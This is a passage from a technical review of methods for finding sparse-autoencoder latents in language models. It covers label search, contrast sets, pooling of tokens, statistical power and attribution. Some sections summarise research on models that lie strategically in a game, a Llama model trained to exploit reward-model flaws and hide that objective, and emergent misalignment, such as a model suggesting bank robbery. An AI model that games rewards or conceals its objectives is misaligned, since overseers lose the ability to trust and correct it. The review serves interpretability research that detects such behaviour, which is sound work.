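The labels may be wrong, as many automated labels are. They may also be right but describe latents for text about deception rather than text that is itself deceptive. A novel in which one character betrays another is about deception, while "I am a Liberal" is deceptive only if the speaker is not one. Dictionaries can contain latents for both kinds of text, and a label such as "deception and manipulation" could describe either kind of latent. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding search returned a document that discussed such loops, while their search through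 latents returned one that repeated itself. They point to a latent with almost the same label as the query.

The model may also spread deception over many latents, in which case suppressing one at a time would change little. The exception with three latents fits this account, but the loss of coherence makes it hard to interpret. As the team acknowledges, a badly damaged model might stop lying only because it can no longer play the game.

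Alternatively, the model may use no concept of deception when it lies in this game. The prompt includes an assigned role and an instruction to play ruthlessly, so the model may only need to work out what a player in that role would say. In that case, the search didn't miss anything, because there was nothing to find.

The relevant latents could also have been missing from the search. The Goodfire dictionary covers a single layer, and the lie could depend on latents in other layers. The dictionary also appears to be the one in which Jiang and colleagues found no labels for 6 percent of the latents. If Goodfire removed harmful features, latents for deception would be obvious candidates, so the dashboard may have left out the ones the team needed.

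The insider-trading result can't show which account is right, because the two experiments used different prompts and models, examined different behaviours, and chose latents in different ways. Trading on inside information is also different from lying about it.

Another possible explanation is the topic of the answers. The labels of the top latents in the 8B dictionary were "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". An answer that makes a trade has to name a quantity and use the format of an order, but a refusal does not. These latents could therefore separate trades from refusals perfectly without representing anything about ethics or deception.

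The samples were small, with 2 to 30 games per model, and the team lost some records when a website closed. The team had no budget for computing and calls its findings preliminary. The study does show that a promising label is not enough to identify a latent that is active during a behaviour or controls it. It provides much less support for the claim that the dictionaries contain no latents for strategic lying.

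### Choosing by label or by data in the same dictionary

A cleaner test keeps the dictionary and the concept fixed and changes only how the searcher picks the latent. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AXBENCH* for 500 concepts at each of four places in the Gemma 2 models. They mainly wanted to compare SAEs with other methods, but they tested two versions of the SAE method that differ only in the choice of latent.

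Each concept was the Neuronpedia label of a latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary. The first version, SAE, used the latent with that label. The second, SAE-A, did not use the labels. Instead, the team recorded each latent's highest activation on 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without, and chose the latent with the highest AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept has a higher activation than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

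The table gives the average AUROC on separate test texts.

| Model and layer | Latent chosen by label | Latent chosen by data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.735 | 0.924 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.755 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.631 | 0.924 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.659 | 0.907 |
| Average | 0.695 | 0.917 |

The dictionaries therefore usually contained a latent that detected the concept much better than the one with the matching label. This was also a best case for searching by label, because the concept and the label were the same words. A searcher who typed the concept would have found the labelled latent immediately.

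Still, the score of 0.917 doesn't mean that the dictionaries had a latent for nearly every concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, while most of the texts without it came from the Gemma model being tested. A latent that responds to GPT-4o mini's style could separate the two groups without representing the concept. This is less likely to work because the test set also includes texts by GPT-4o mini that use a related word in a different sense. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so vocabulary was enough to identify most concepts. Some of the latents that SAE-A chose may represent a word typical of the concept rather than the concept itself.

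Wu and colleagues attribute the labelled latents' weak performance at least partly to the labels, which they describe as skewed toward individual tokens and poor at capturing abstract ideas. Low sensitivity in the latents themselves could also weaken performance.

Choosing latents by data did not help with steering. The team amplified each latent while the model followed ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Latents chosen by label averaged 0.165 and latents chosen by data averaged 0.157, while asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894. One likely reason that choosing by data did not help is that the training texts gave SAE-A information only about detection.

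### Latents chosen from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen also used labelled data to choose latents, but their latents steered much better. They matched latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts from 11 forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports.

For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if this share was above a threshold. They scored each pair of a latent and a tag with a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common the tag is and penalises false positives heavily. If 1 percent of posts have a tag, each false positive counts about ten times as much as in the ordinary score. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that scored low on a measure of their effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

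They tested the pairs on Gemma 2 9B with the steering benchmark of Wu and colleagues. For several forums, the latents did about as well as LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that the benchmark uses as a reference. Wu and colleagues reported scores of about 0.6 for LoRA on this model, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for SAEs. The steered answers were often odd. Asked to say "good evening" in French with the "alcohol" latent amplified, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking.

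It would be tempting to credit the whole improvement to the choice of latents, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts tested | 500 labels per layer, including those with poor latents | The 50 best pairs of a latent and a tag |
| Wording of the concepts | Automated labels | Short tags, such as "china" and "alcohol" |
| Dictionaries | 16 thousand latents, less sparse | 131 thousand latents, about ten active per token |
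| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Steering method | Add the latent's direction | Hold the latent's activation at a fixed value |
| Strengths tried | 14 | 20 |

Jørgensen and Hansen also list steering strength as a difference. They set it separately for each latent and write that the earlier benchmark used one value for all latents. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so steering strength may not explain much.

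Simpler concepts explain some of the improvement. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, probably because "alcohol" is easier for a model to interpret than a long automated description. But the latents gained more than prompting did. Their rating for including the concept was far below prompting's with Neuronpedia's labels, but almost as high with the tags.

Another comparison suggests that steering depends on which latents are chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen gave the latents selected by their method their original Neuronpedia labels and compared them with random latents that also had their original labels. The selected latents steered better, even when the selection didn't use the measure of their effect on the output. The new labels can't explain this difference, because neither group had them. Dictionaries with more active latents gave similar results,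 so sparsity seemed to matter little.

Errors by the language model that rated the answers may have lowered the scores. With the "cavalry" latent amplified, the answering model turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, but the rater gave the answer zero on whether it included the concept. With the "spain" latent amplified, the answering model wrote a comment in Spanish in some code, and again got zero.

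The method may not work for every model or concept. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with latents chosen in the same way, and their Gemma result covers only the pairs that the method ranked highest. Someone searching for a particular concept may find that its latent isn't among the 50 best, or that no forum has a tag for the concept. Stack Exchange users are unlikely to tag a post "non-apology", for example, so the searcher would have to collect and label the texts themselves.

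## Comparing activations with and without the concept

A searcher who can collect examples of a concept can rank latents without using any labels. With a contrast set, the usual score for each latent is

s = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on texts without it)

A latent has a separate activation on every token, so the searcher also has to pool these activations into one number per text, usually the average or the maximum.

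This method can find latents whose labels are wrong or missing. But the right latent can rank far down the list because of poorly chosen texts or the way the searcher scores and pools the activations.

### One contrast set, different rankings

Researchers use many scores besides the difference in means. Some scores take the difference or ratio of how often a latent is active in each group. Cohen's d divides the difference in means by the typical spread within the groups, so that a latent doesn't rank highly just because its activations are large. Researchers also use the AUROC and the F1 score. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, which looks for latents that match the wing markings of butterflies, uses a rescaled AUROC, 2·|AUROC − 0.5|. This gives a high score to latents that are reliably weaker or reliably stronger when the trait is present.

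Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering models toward broad concepts such as animals and countries, rank latents by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Among examples with the concept, TP is the number on which the latent is active, and FN is the number on which it is inactive. FP and TN are the active and inactive counts for examples without the concept. A latent that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1, and one with no relation to the concept scores 0.

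These scores can rank latents very differently. Suppose a searcher has 100 non-apologies and 100 sincere apologies. Latent A is active at strength 40 on 10 of the non-apologies and on no other text. Latent B is active at strength 3 on 80 of the non-apologies and 20 of the sincere apologies. Latent C is active on every text, at strength 12 on the non-apologies and 10 on the sincere apologies.

| Score | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Winner |
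|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | A |
| Difference in firing frequency | 10 points | 60 points | 0 points | B |
| Ratio of firing frequencies (adding 0.01 to each) | 11 | 3.9 | 1 | A |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.00 | C |
| F1, counting any activity as a "yes" | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.67 | B |
| MCC, counting any activity as a "yes" | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0 | B |

Latent A might represent one kind of non-apology, and its few strong activations give it the largest difference in means. Latent C separates the groups perfectly by activation strength, but it looks useless under any score that only counts whether a latent is active. Latent B is the best choice for covering most non-apologies, but it has the smallest difference in means.

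The choice of metric may matter less in practice. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked the latents of one dictionary by Cohen's d, AUROC and the ratio of firing frequencies, and found that the three lists of 100 overlapped substantially. However, to be listed, a latent also had to meet minimums for Cohen's d, AUROC and statistical significance. The lists based on AUROC and firing frequency had the same average Cohen's d and AUROC to three decimal places, and one list for another model had only 78 latents. The filters may therefore have left so few latents that the lists would overlap however they were ranked.

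### The concept on both sides, or on neither

The simplest way a contrast set fails is that both groups contain the concept. If a fraction p of the texts in the first group and a fraction q in the second contain it, the expected difference in mean activation is p − q times what it would be if the groups were perfectly separated. If p is 90 percent and q is 30 percent, the difference falls to 60 percent of its full size, and the searcher needs about 2.8 times as many texts to measure a weak effect with the same certainty.

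Texts chosen for lacking a concept can contain it by accident. Some apologies that a searcher labels sincere will be evasive, and a random sample of web text will contain a little of almost everything. Ma and colleagues used such a sample as their texts without reasoning, and some of those texts probably contain reasoning. A searcher can also include the same concept in both sets on purpose. Comparing evasive apologies with sincere ones cancels out any latent for apologies in general, which helps isolate evasiveness but makes the comparison unsuitable for finding the latent for apologies.

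The latent may also not activate on any of the texts. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) describes a latent that is active at more than 50 positions in one text and at none in another. A searcher whose examples all resemble the second text would score this latent at zero.

As a precaution, researchers can check that the examples make the model represent the concept. Appapogu and colleagues had GPT-5 write sentences that end with an instance of the concept, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". They removed the last word and recorded the activations just before it. The missing word was among the model's five most likely continuations at least 70 percent of the time. A sentence that fails this check can still be useful, since the model may have predicted a different country.

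Two reasonable collections of text for the same concept can produce very different shortlists. Ma and colleagues ranked latents once using worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and once using step-by-step answers to general questions. The two top-100 lists shared only about 11 to 32 latents, depending on the model and layer, so a search using either collection would have missed most of the other's top 100.

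### Wording that comes with the concept

The comparison can also easily rank latents for other things above the one the searcher wants, because texts with a concept usually differ from other texts in topic and wording too. For example, answers that make a trade may mention quantities that refusals leave out.

Ma and colleagues tested for this with latents that seemed to represent reasoning. They compared 1,000 texts containing step-by-step reasoning with 1,000 pieces of web text, all cut to 64 tokens, and took the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d. For each latent, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into the web text. If a latent represented reasoning, adding three words such as "wait" or "therefore" shouldn't change its activation much.

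Inserting words made between 45 and 90 percent of the latents measurably more active across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection. This range includes quite small increases, and the team counted only the strongest result for each latent after trying several ways of inserting words. If only large effects are counted, with a Cohen's d of at least 0.8, the range is 23 to 66 percent.

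The team then examined 248 of the latents that had passed this test. They used Gemini 3 Pro to form a hypothesis about what each latent responded to and to write texts that could disprove it. Some texts contained the hypothesized pattern but no reasoning. Others paraphrased reasoning that had strongly activated the latent, to test whether the activation would fall below 5 percent of its maximum. The model classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning latents. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook.

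This standard was demanding because a few successful counterexamples could disqualify a latent, and even latents with one clear meaning are often inactive on some texts that fit it. The study also looked only at latents near the top of the list, so it can't rule out a reasoning latent at rank 500. It gives good evidence that latents that respond to wording can fill a shortlist, but it doesn't show that the searches missed a reasoning latent, because nobody knows whether the dictionaries contain one.

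Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why they might have nothing for a contrast to find. They model the activations during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text and spreads evenly over many other directions. An idealised SAE has a latent for every one of these directions. If it penalises the sum of the activations, it reduces each one by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero.

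Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4 and g spreads over 100 directions. The cue's latent has an activation of 0.8. The component along each of the other directions is typically 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so almost all of their latents are inactive. About 1 percent of the squared length of g remains. The dictionary has all the right directions, but a comparison of activations would find little except the cue. Real SAEs are more complicated, and the team presents the calculation only as motivation for its experiments.

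The best defence is to make the two groups as similar as possible in everything except the concept. For non-apologies, the searcher could rewrite a company's evasive statement so that the company admits fault, keeping the topic, length and tone the same. The searcher should also vary the wording within each group, so that no single phrase separates the two groups.

### Which tokens to pool

Even with a good contrast set, a search can miss the right latent because of how it pools activations across tokens. Suppose the latent for non-apologies has an activation of 8 on each of two tokens in a 200-token statement and is inactive on the rest, so it averages 0.08. A latent for business language with an activation of 0.5 on every token averages 0.5 and ranks higher. Ranking by maximum activation instead puts the non-apology latent first, with 8 against 0.5. But the maximum also ranks latents highly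 if they spike once by accident, which is more likely in longer texts, so the texts with and without the concept need to have similar lengths.

Some researchers compare activations only on the last token, just before the model answers. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured what this can miss. They selected latents that seemed relevant to tasks such as naming the language of a country, then used last-token data alone to predict the effect of switching each one off. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the prediction was close to zero for about a third of the latents, although an estimate covering all tokens showed some effect. Nearly all of these latents were never active on the last token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-token prediction missed the effect for only 4 percent of latents, but the sample had just 23.

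Pooling too many tokens can be just as harmful. An independent researcher studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The researcher used a public dataset of 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals this objective and one that admits it. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, 43 were more active on the concealing answers after a strict correction for the number of latents tested. This difference disappeared when the comparison covered whole conversations instead of just the answers.

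If the answer makes up a tenth of the conversation, averaging activations over the whole conversation shrinks the difference between the two groups about tenfold. In a paired test, the random variation shrinks too, because both answers in a pair follow the same prompt and its effect cancels out. The write-up describes a paired test, but the published code treats the two groups as unrelated samples. Differences between prompts then stay in the data as noise, which could easily hide the diluted difference.

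The code also averages the model's raw activations before passing them to the SAE. This can hide a latent that is active on only a few tokens. Suppose a latent's encoder score is 8 on one token and −2 on each of 19 others. Encoding each token first gives one activation of 8 and nineteen zeros, which average 0.4. Averaging first gives a score of −1.5, so the latent appears inactive. This may have happened often, since only 54 latents had a p-value below 0.001, and chance alone would produce about 66 if all the latents were active.

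The 43 latents may also partly reflect wording. One responds to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to answers that begin by praising the question. The second was also more active on the concealing answers in the original Llama model, though the difference was about half as large, so it partly reflects a style that existed before the deceptive training. The count of 43 may be slightly too high, since one of the five latents listed as examples has a p-value above the stated threshold.

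### The cost of scanning a million latents

Searching a whole dictionary involves a huge number of comparisons, so some latents will differ between the groups by chance. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of latents. For a million latents, this gives 5×10⁻⁸, so a latent's average difference must be about 5.45 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

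The number of pairs needed is

n = ((z + 0.84) / d)²

where z is the required number of standard errors, 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and d is the effect size, meaning the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The table uses an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is fairly weak.

| Latents tested | Significance threshold | Required z | Pairs needed |
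|---|---|---|---|
| 1, named in advance | 0.05 | 1.96 | 196 |
| 16,384 | 3.1×10⁻⁶ | 4.67 | 759 |
| 1,000,000 | 5×10⁻⁸ | 5.45 | 990 |

Testing a million latents takes about 990 matched pairs, which is only about five times as many as testing one, but few searchers have that many. With 100 pairs and the same effect, a latent chosen in advance has a 52 percent chance of reaching significance, compared with about 3 in 10,000 for the same latent in a scan of a million. A searcher who finds a plausible candidate through a label search can therefore test it with far less data than a scan would need.

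Reading the top of the list without a significance test doesn't avoid the problem. With 100 pairs, a latent with this effect would typically score two standard errors above zero, but about 23,000 of a million unrelated latents would score higher by luck. Giving the right latent an 80 percent chance of reaching the top 50 takes about 560 pairs.

An average difference of a full standard deviation can be detected with 40 pairs, even among a million latents. With 3,573 pairs, a paired test in the concealment analysis could have detected effects of about 0.1 standard deviations. These figures assume that the averages roughly follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for a latent that is active on only a few texts. Bonferroni is also stricter than a search requires, because someone who plans to inspect the shortlist anyway can tolerate some false hits in exchange for fewer misses.

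### Subtracting before or after encoding

A researcher can avoid comparing tens of thousands of latent activations by averaging the model's raw activations over each group, subtracting one average from the other, and running the difference vector through the SAE. Such vectors are also called steering vectors, because adding one to the model's activations often pushes its behaviour toward the concept. The latents that activate when the SAE encodes the difference vector should be the ones that make up the difference.

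In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed that this list can be nearly meaningless. For two sets of activations, x₁ and x₂, the two procedures compute different things:

Encode, then subtract: σ(W_enc x₁ + b_enc) − σ(W_enc x₂ + b_enc)

Subtract, then encode: σ(W_enc (x₁ − x₂) + b_enc)

If we ignore σ, the constant b_enc cancels in the first formula but remains in the second. It can outweigh the other terms there because a difference vector is usually much shorter than the activations the SAE was built for.

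The team tested this on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, with 340 pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions and a Gemma Scope dictionary. The strongest latent in the decomposed vector had an activation of 95. The team then gave the SAE a vector of zeros, which contains no information, and the same latent was again the strongest, at 89. Four of the top five latents were the same for both vectors.

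Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations are strongly negative along the direction of that top latent, whatever the text, and the SAE has learned a large positive constant to compensate. Subtracting one group from the other removes this shared negative component, so nothing offsets the constant.

The shortcut also misses every latent that is weaker when the concept is present. Among the latents that were active on either group of answers, 51 percent were more active on the answers that resisted correction or were neutral. An SAE can't output negative activations, so these latents get zero. They can also make an unrelated latent activate. Latent 14004 was active mainly on the answers without corrigibility, and latent 3517 was rarely active on either group. But the two point in nearly opposite directions, so the SAE encodes a strong negative component along 14004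 as a positive activation of 3517.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations with and without the concept separately, then subtracting the results. This avoids both faults, but they left testing it to later work. Someone who decomposes a difference vector and finds no relevant latent has therefore hardly searched the dictionary.

### Ten latents out of two million

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is one of the best examples of a successful contrast. It studies why a model that learns to give bad advice on one subject, such as car maintenance, can start giving malicious answers on others, which is called emergent misalignment. For instance, when asked for quick ways to make money, such a model suggested robbing a bank.

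The team ran GPT-4o from before and after this training on the same 44 prompts, which tend to bring out the behaviour, so that the topics stayed constant. They averaged each latent's activation over all tokens except those in the system message, then subtracted the average before training from the average after. They ranked the 2.1 million latents in their dictionary by the average increase over nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.

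They then amplified each of the 1,000 latents in the original model and measured how often the model gave malicious answers. Suppressing the ten latents with the strongest effects also reduced misalignment in the misaligned models. Their original ranks show how much the length of a shortlist can matter.

| Latents inspected | Number of the ten found | Newly found latents, with their ranks |
|---|---|---|
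| 9 | 0 | none |
| 100 | 4 | toxic persona (10), sarcasm and satire (31), sarcasm in fiction (55), sarcastic advice (89) |
| 300 | 7 | understatement (249), scathing reviews (269), conflict in fiction (274) |
| 1,000 | 10 | "what not to do" (340), miscellaneous fiction (401), first-person narrative (573) |

The toxic persona latent, which is active on speech by morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect but ranked tenth by association. None of the nine latents above it made the final ten. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between association and effect. The latent with the strongest statistical link to the model's output had the largest steering effect in only one of 28 comparisons.

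Averaging activations over nearly all tokens worked here, probably because many of these latents track properties of long passages, such as a sarcastic tone, rather than particular words. If a latent is active on only a few tokens, averaging can make it hard to detect.

The team also compared activations on the training data itself instead of the 44 prompts, which didn't require knowing the bad behaviour in advance. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. But the team needed prompts that elicit the behaviour to show that these latents affected it.

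Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and could grade it automatically, and the training was short and narrow, so its effects stood out. They also steered only the top 1,000 latents. Equally important latents could rank lower, so their results don't show what share of the relevant latents the search found.

The approach has since worked on other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after similar training and again found increases in latents for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas. Amplifying a single latent in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The training also weakened latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Someone who sorts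 latents by increase in activation and reads only the top of the list would miss these, so it is worth checking the bottom too.

### The smallest sufficient set

A ranking doesn't determine how many latents to keep, so Appapogu and colleagues tried the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 latents by MCC for each concept and reported the best result. On Gemma 3 1B, the chosen latents still scored 0.99 out of 2 for steering, compared with 1.59 for the best method. This gap doesn't prove that the ranking picked the wrong latents, because the steering methods also differed. The team mixed the latents' directions in random amounts, about half of them negative, although an SAE latent is never negative. The better methods also started from the average activation for the concept, which accounted for much of their advantage.

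Efficient Semantic Sparse Identification (*ESSI*; Baker, 2026) chooses the number of latents automatically. Baker developed it for SDXL-Turbo, an image-generation model, and tested it on 20 kinds of object, including birds, towers and humans. For each kind, Baker generated 25 images and used a separate program to mark the region containing the object. Each latent's score is its share of all latent activation in those regions minus its share in the regions of other objects.

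The method then trains classifiers to tell the patches inside the marked region from the patches outside it. Both kinds of patch come from the same images, so they share the same prompt and style. It looks for the smallest number k, up to 64, that satisfies

accuracy with the top k latents ≥ 0.95 × accuracy with all latents

A binary search finds k with little computation. It tries a middle value, then continues in the lower or upper half of the range depending on whether that value was enough. The selection takes about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron, an older method that generates images to compare different settings.

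If no k up to 64 is enough, ESSI uses 64, or all the latents with a positive score if there are fewer. It therefore always returns a set of latents and never reports that a concept is absent. Recording that the search reached this limit would show only that the top 64 latents in this ranking were not enough. The concept might be spread over 100 latents, or the ranking might have put an essential one in 80th place. The binary search can also miss a sufficient set if adding latents sometimes lowers the accuracy, although Baker logs the values of k it tries, so this can be checked.

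Reaching the target is also weak evidence, because the target depends on the accuracy of the classifier that uses all the latents. Suppose an object covers 10 percent of the patches, so a classifier that always answers "no" is right 90 percent of the time. If the classifier with all the latents is 94 percent accurate, the target is only 89.3 percent, and a classifier with a single useless latent would reach it by always answering "no".

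The results for humans show that a set of latents can pass this kind of test and still be incomplete. Baker scored removal by averaging how often the object disappeared from images that should contain it and how often other objects remained recognisable. Doing nothing scores about 0.5. Removing humans with ESSI's latents scored 0.51, while SAeUron's latents from the same dictionary scored 0.87. Each method's strength was tuned by trying several values, so a badly chosen strength probably doesn't explain ESSI's low score. The dictionary evidently contained latents that could remove humans, and ESSI's selection missed at least some of them. Yet ESSI's latents were better than SAeUron's at adding a human to an image when both used automatically chosen strengths, because adding a concept takes only some of its latents, while removing it takes nearly all of them.

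## Tracing a behaviour back to latents

A contrast set shows which latents are active alongside a concept, but those latents may not cause the model's behaviour. Attribution starts from the behaviour and requires no labels or collection of texts about the concept, so it can also help when nobody knows which concept to look for.

### Activation times gradient

Take the model that answered "No" when asked whether a company accepts blame. One way to measure its preference for "No" over "Yes" is

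m = log P("No") − log P("Yes")

In ablation, the researcher sets a latent's activation to zero, reruns the model and records how far m falls.

Attribution estimates this fall from the gradient ∂m/∂a, the rate at which m changes when the latent's activation, a, changes very slightly. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, the fall would be

attribution = a · ∂m/∂a

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applies this to SAE latents and also uses a version for pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher", which should be followed by "is", and "The teachers", which should be followed by "are". For a pair, the estimate is the gradient times the difference between the latent's activations on the two prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every latent at once.

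Ablating every active latent separately on a 200-token prompt, with 100 active per token, takes 20,000 forward passes for a single layer. Most researchers therefore use attribution to make a shortlist and ablate only the latents on it. These tests rule out latents whose effects attribution overestimated, but they can't recover latents left off the shortlist because attribution underestimated them.

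### When the effect saturates

An estimate can be far too low when the model already has more evidence than it needs. Suppose three latents are active and the preference for "No" is

m = 5·S(a₁ + a₂ − 4) + 0.5·a₃

where S(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends.

| Latent | Activation | Gradient | Attribution | True effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
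| 1. Evasive apologies | 6 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 4.31 |
| 2. "If anyone was offended" | 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 3. Short negative answers | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two latents put the model on the flat top of the curve, where a small change makes almost no difference. But completely removing the first latent moves the model to the bottom. Attribution underestimates that latent's effect by a factor of eight and ranks it below the latent for short answers. A searcher who tested only the top-ranked latent would miss it.

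One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between zero and the actual activation, which takes more computation. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues use, the estimate for the first latent rises from 0.53 to 4.43, close to the true value.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a correction that needs less compute and also accounts for how quickly the gradient changes. (They are not the Zhang and Wang who studied dominant latents.) In the invented example, it raises the estimate to 2.06, which is only half the true effect but enough to rank the right latent first.

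A real example comes from GPT-2, tested on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the next word should be "John". One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, had the seventh-largest true effect on the answer. Attribution underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

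The problem may be much smaller for individual latents. On the same task, Zhang and Wang found correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996 between the estimates and the true effects for about 2,500 latents in each of two GPT-2 dictionaries. Changing one latent probably disturbs the model less than changing a whole head, so the gradient varies less. But this was one simple task in a small model, and Templeton and colleagues found a looser match in Claude 3 Sonnet. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate in most of Pythia-70M, but too low in the earliest layers.

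### Latents that are inactive on the prompt

Attribution multiplies the gradient by the activation, so a latent that is inactive on the prompt scores zero. With 100 active latents per token, a 200-token prompt can activate at most 20,000 latents. In a dictionary of 2 million latents, at least 99 percent would therefore score zero, whatever they represent.

Even prompts that lead to the same answer can activate different latents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They looked for a latent that was active on all twelve, as a general latent for saying "during" should be, and found none. Each latent was active on only some of the prompts, and latents in larger dictionaries were more specific. A search from one prompt would miss the latents that the model uses on the others. (These latents came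 from a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLP components across many layers.)

Sometimes a latent matters because it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" latents in Claude that other latents suppress when a question mentions someone the model has learned about. If the model gives a made-up fact about an unfamiliar person, something may have wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" latents. The team's graphs leave out inactive latents by default, so to find them the team compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at latents that were active on at least one question in each pair.

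The formula that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use at OpenAI can give an inactive latent a score. It ignores the encoder and measures how far the model's activations extend in the latent's direction, compared with their average over many prompts:

score = −(g · d)((x − x̄) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, x is the model's activations at one token, x̄ is their average, and g is the gradient of the loss, where the loss is lower when the observed answer is more probable. A latent scores highly if moving the activations along its direction would make the answer more probable and the activations are already much further along that direction than average. But a latent can also score highly because another latent with a similar direction is active.

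### Latents that don't affect this answer

A latent can be active and represent the right concept but still have no effect on the chosen output. If the question about the company's statement were "Which airline wrote this?", the non-apology latent might be just as active, but its gradient would be close to zero. The low score would be correct for that answer, but it couldn't be used to tell whether the dictionary contains the concept.

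Averaging attributions over prompts can hide a latent that affects m. If the latent raises m by 2 on half the prompts and lowers m by 2 on the other half, its average attribution is zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, avoid this by taking the absolute value of each estimate before averaging.

Some methods also leave out certain routes through the model. Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs, which trace the steps from the prompt through the latents to the answer. They keep the calculation linear by holding fixed which earlier tokens the model attends to, so the graphs can't show latents that affect the answer by changing where the model attends.

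A graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended left out the most important step. It traced the answer "B" to latents for the letter B and for text following "(b)", but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Researchers later found three latents in the dictionary that the graph had not revealed. These seemed to be active on correct answers, and interventions confirmed that they played a crucial role.

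### Backup pathways and cancellation

Attribution and ablation can both miss a latent when another latent can produce the same effect. In the invented formula, suppose the second latent also has an activation of 6. The model is now so far along the flat part of the curve that the first two latents each have an attribution of only 0.01. Switching off either one lowers m by 0.59, but switching off both lowers it by 4.91, so a searcher would have to test them together to discover how much they matter.

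Other parts of a model can also compensate when one part is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was switched off, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that the same happens with single attention heads and on ordinary training text, although the repair is imperfect and noisy. Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, which rescales the model's activations. Removing one contribution makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains.

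*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some components already work against others in the undamaged model. When a researcher switches off a component, the opposition to it weakens, which can be mistaken for the model repairing itself.

Opposing effects of this kind are a particular problem for attribution. Suppose a latent directly raises m by 5 but also triggers a later component that lowers it by 4.5, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10 percent, the estimated total falls to 0.05, a tenth of its true value. Kramár and colleagues found errors like this and reduced them by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. For most latents with opposing effects, blocking at least one of the layers breaks up the cancellation.

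They also suggest a check for components that attribution has missed. After testing the highest-scoring ones, the researcher changes random groups of the rest. A group with a large effect probably contains an important component. Most of this evidence comes from attention heads, neurons and whole layers, so it is less clear how often backup and cancellation hide SAE latents.

### Effects outside the dictionary

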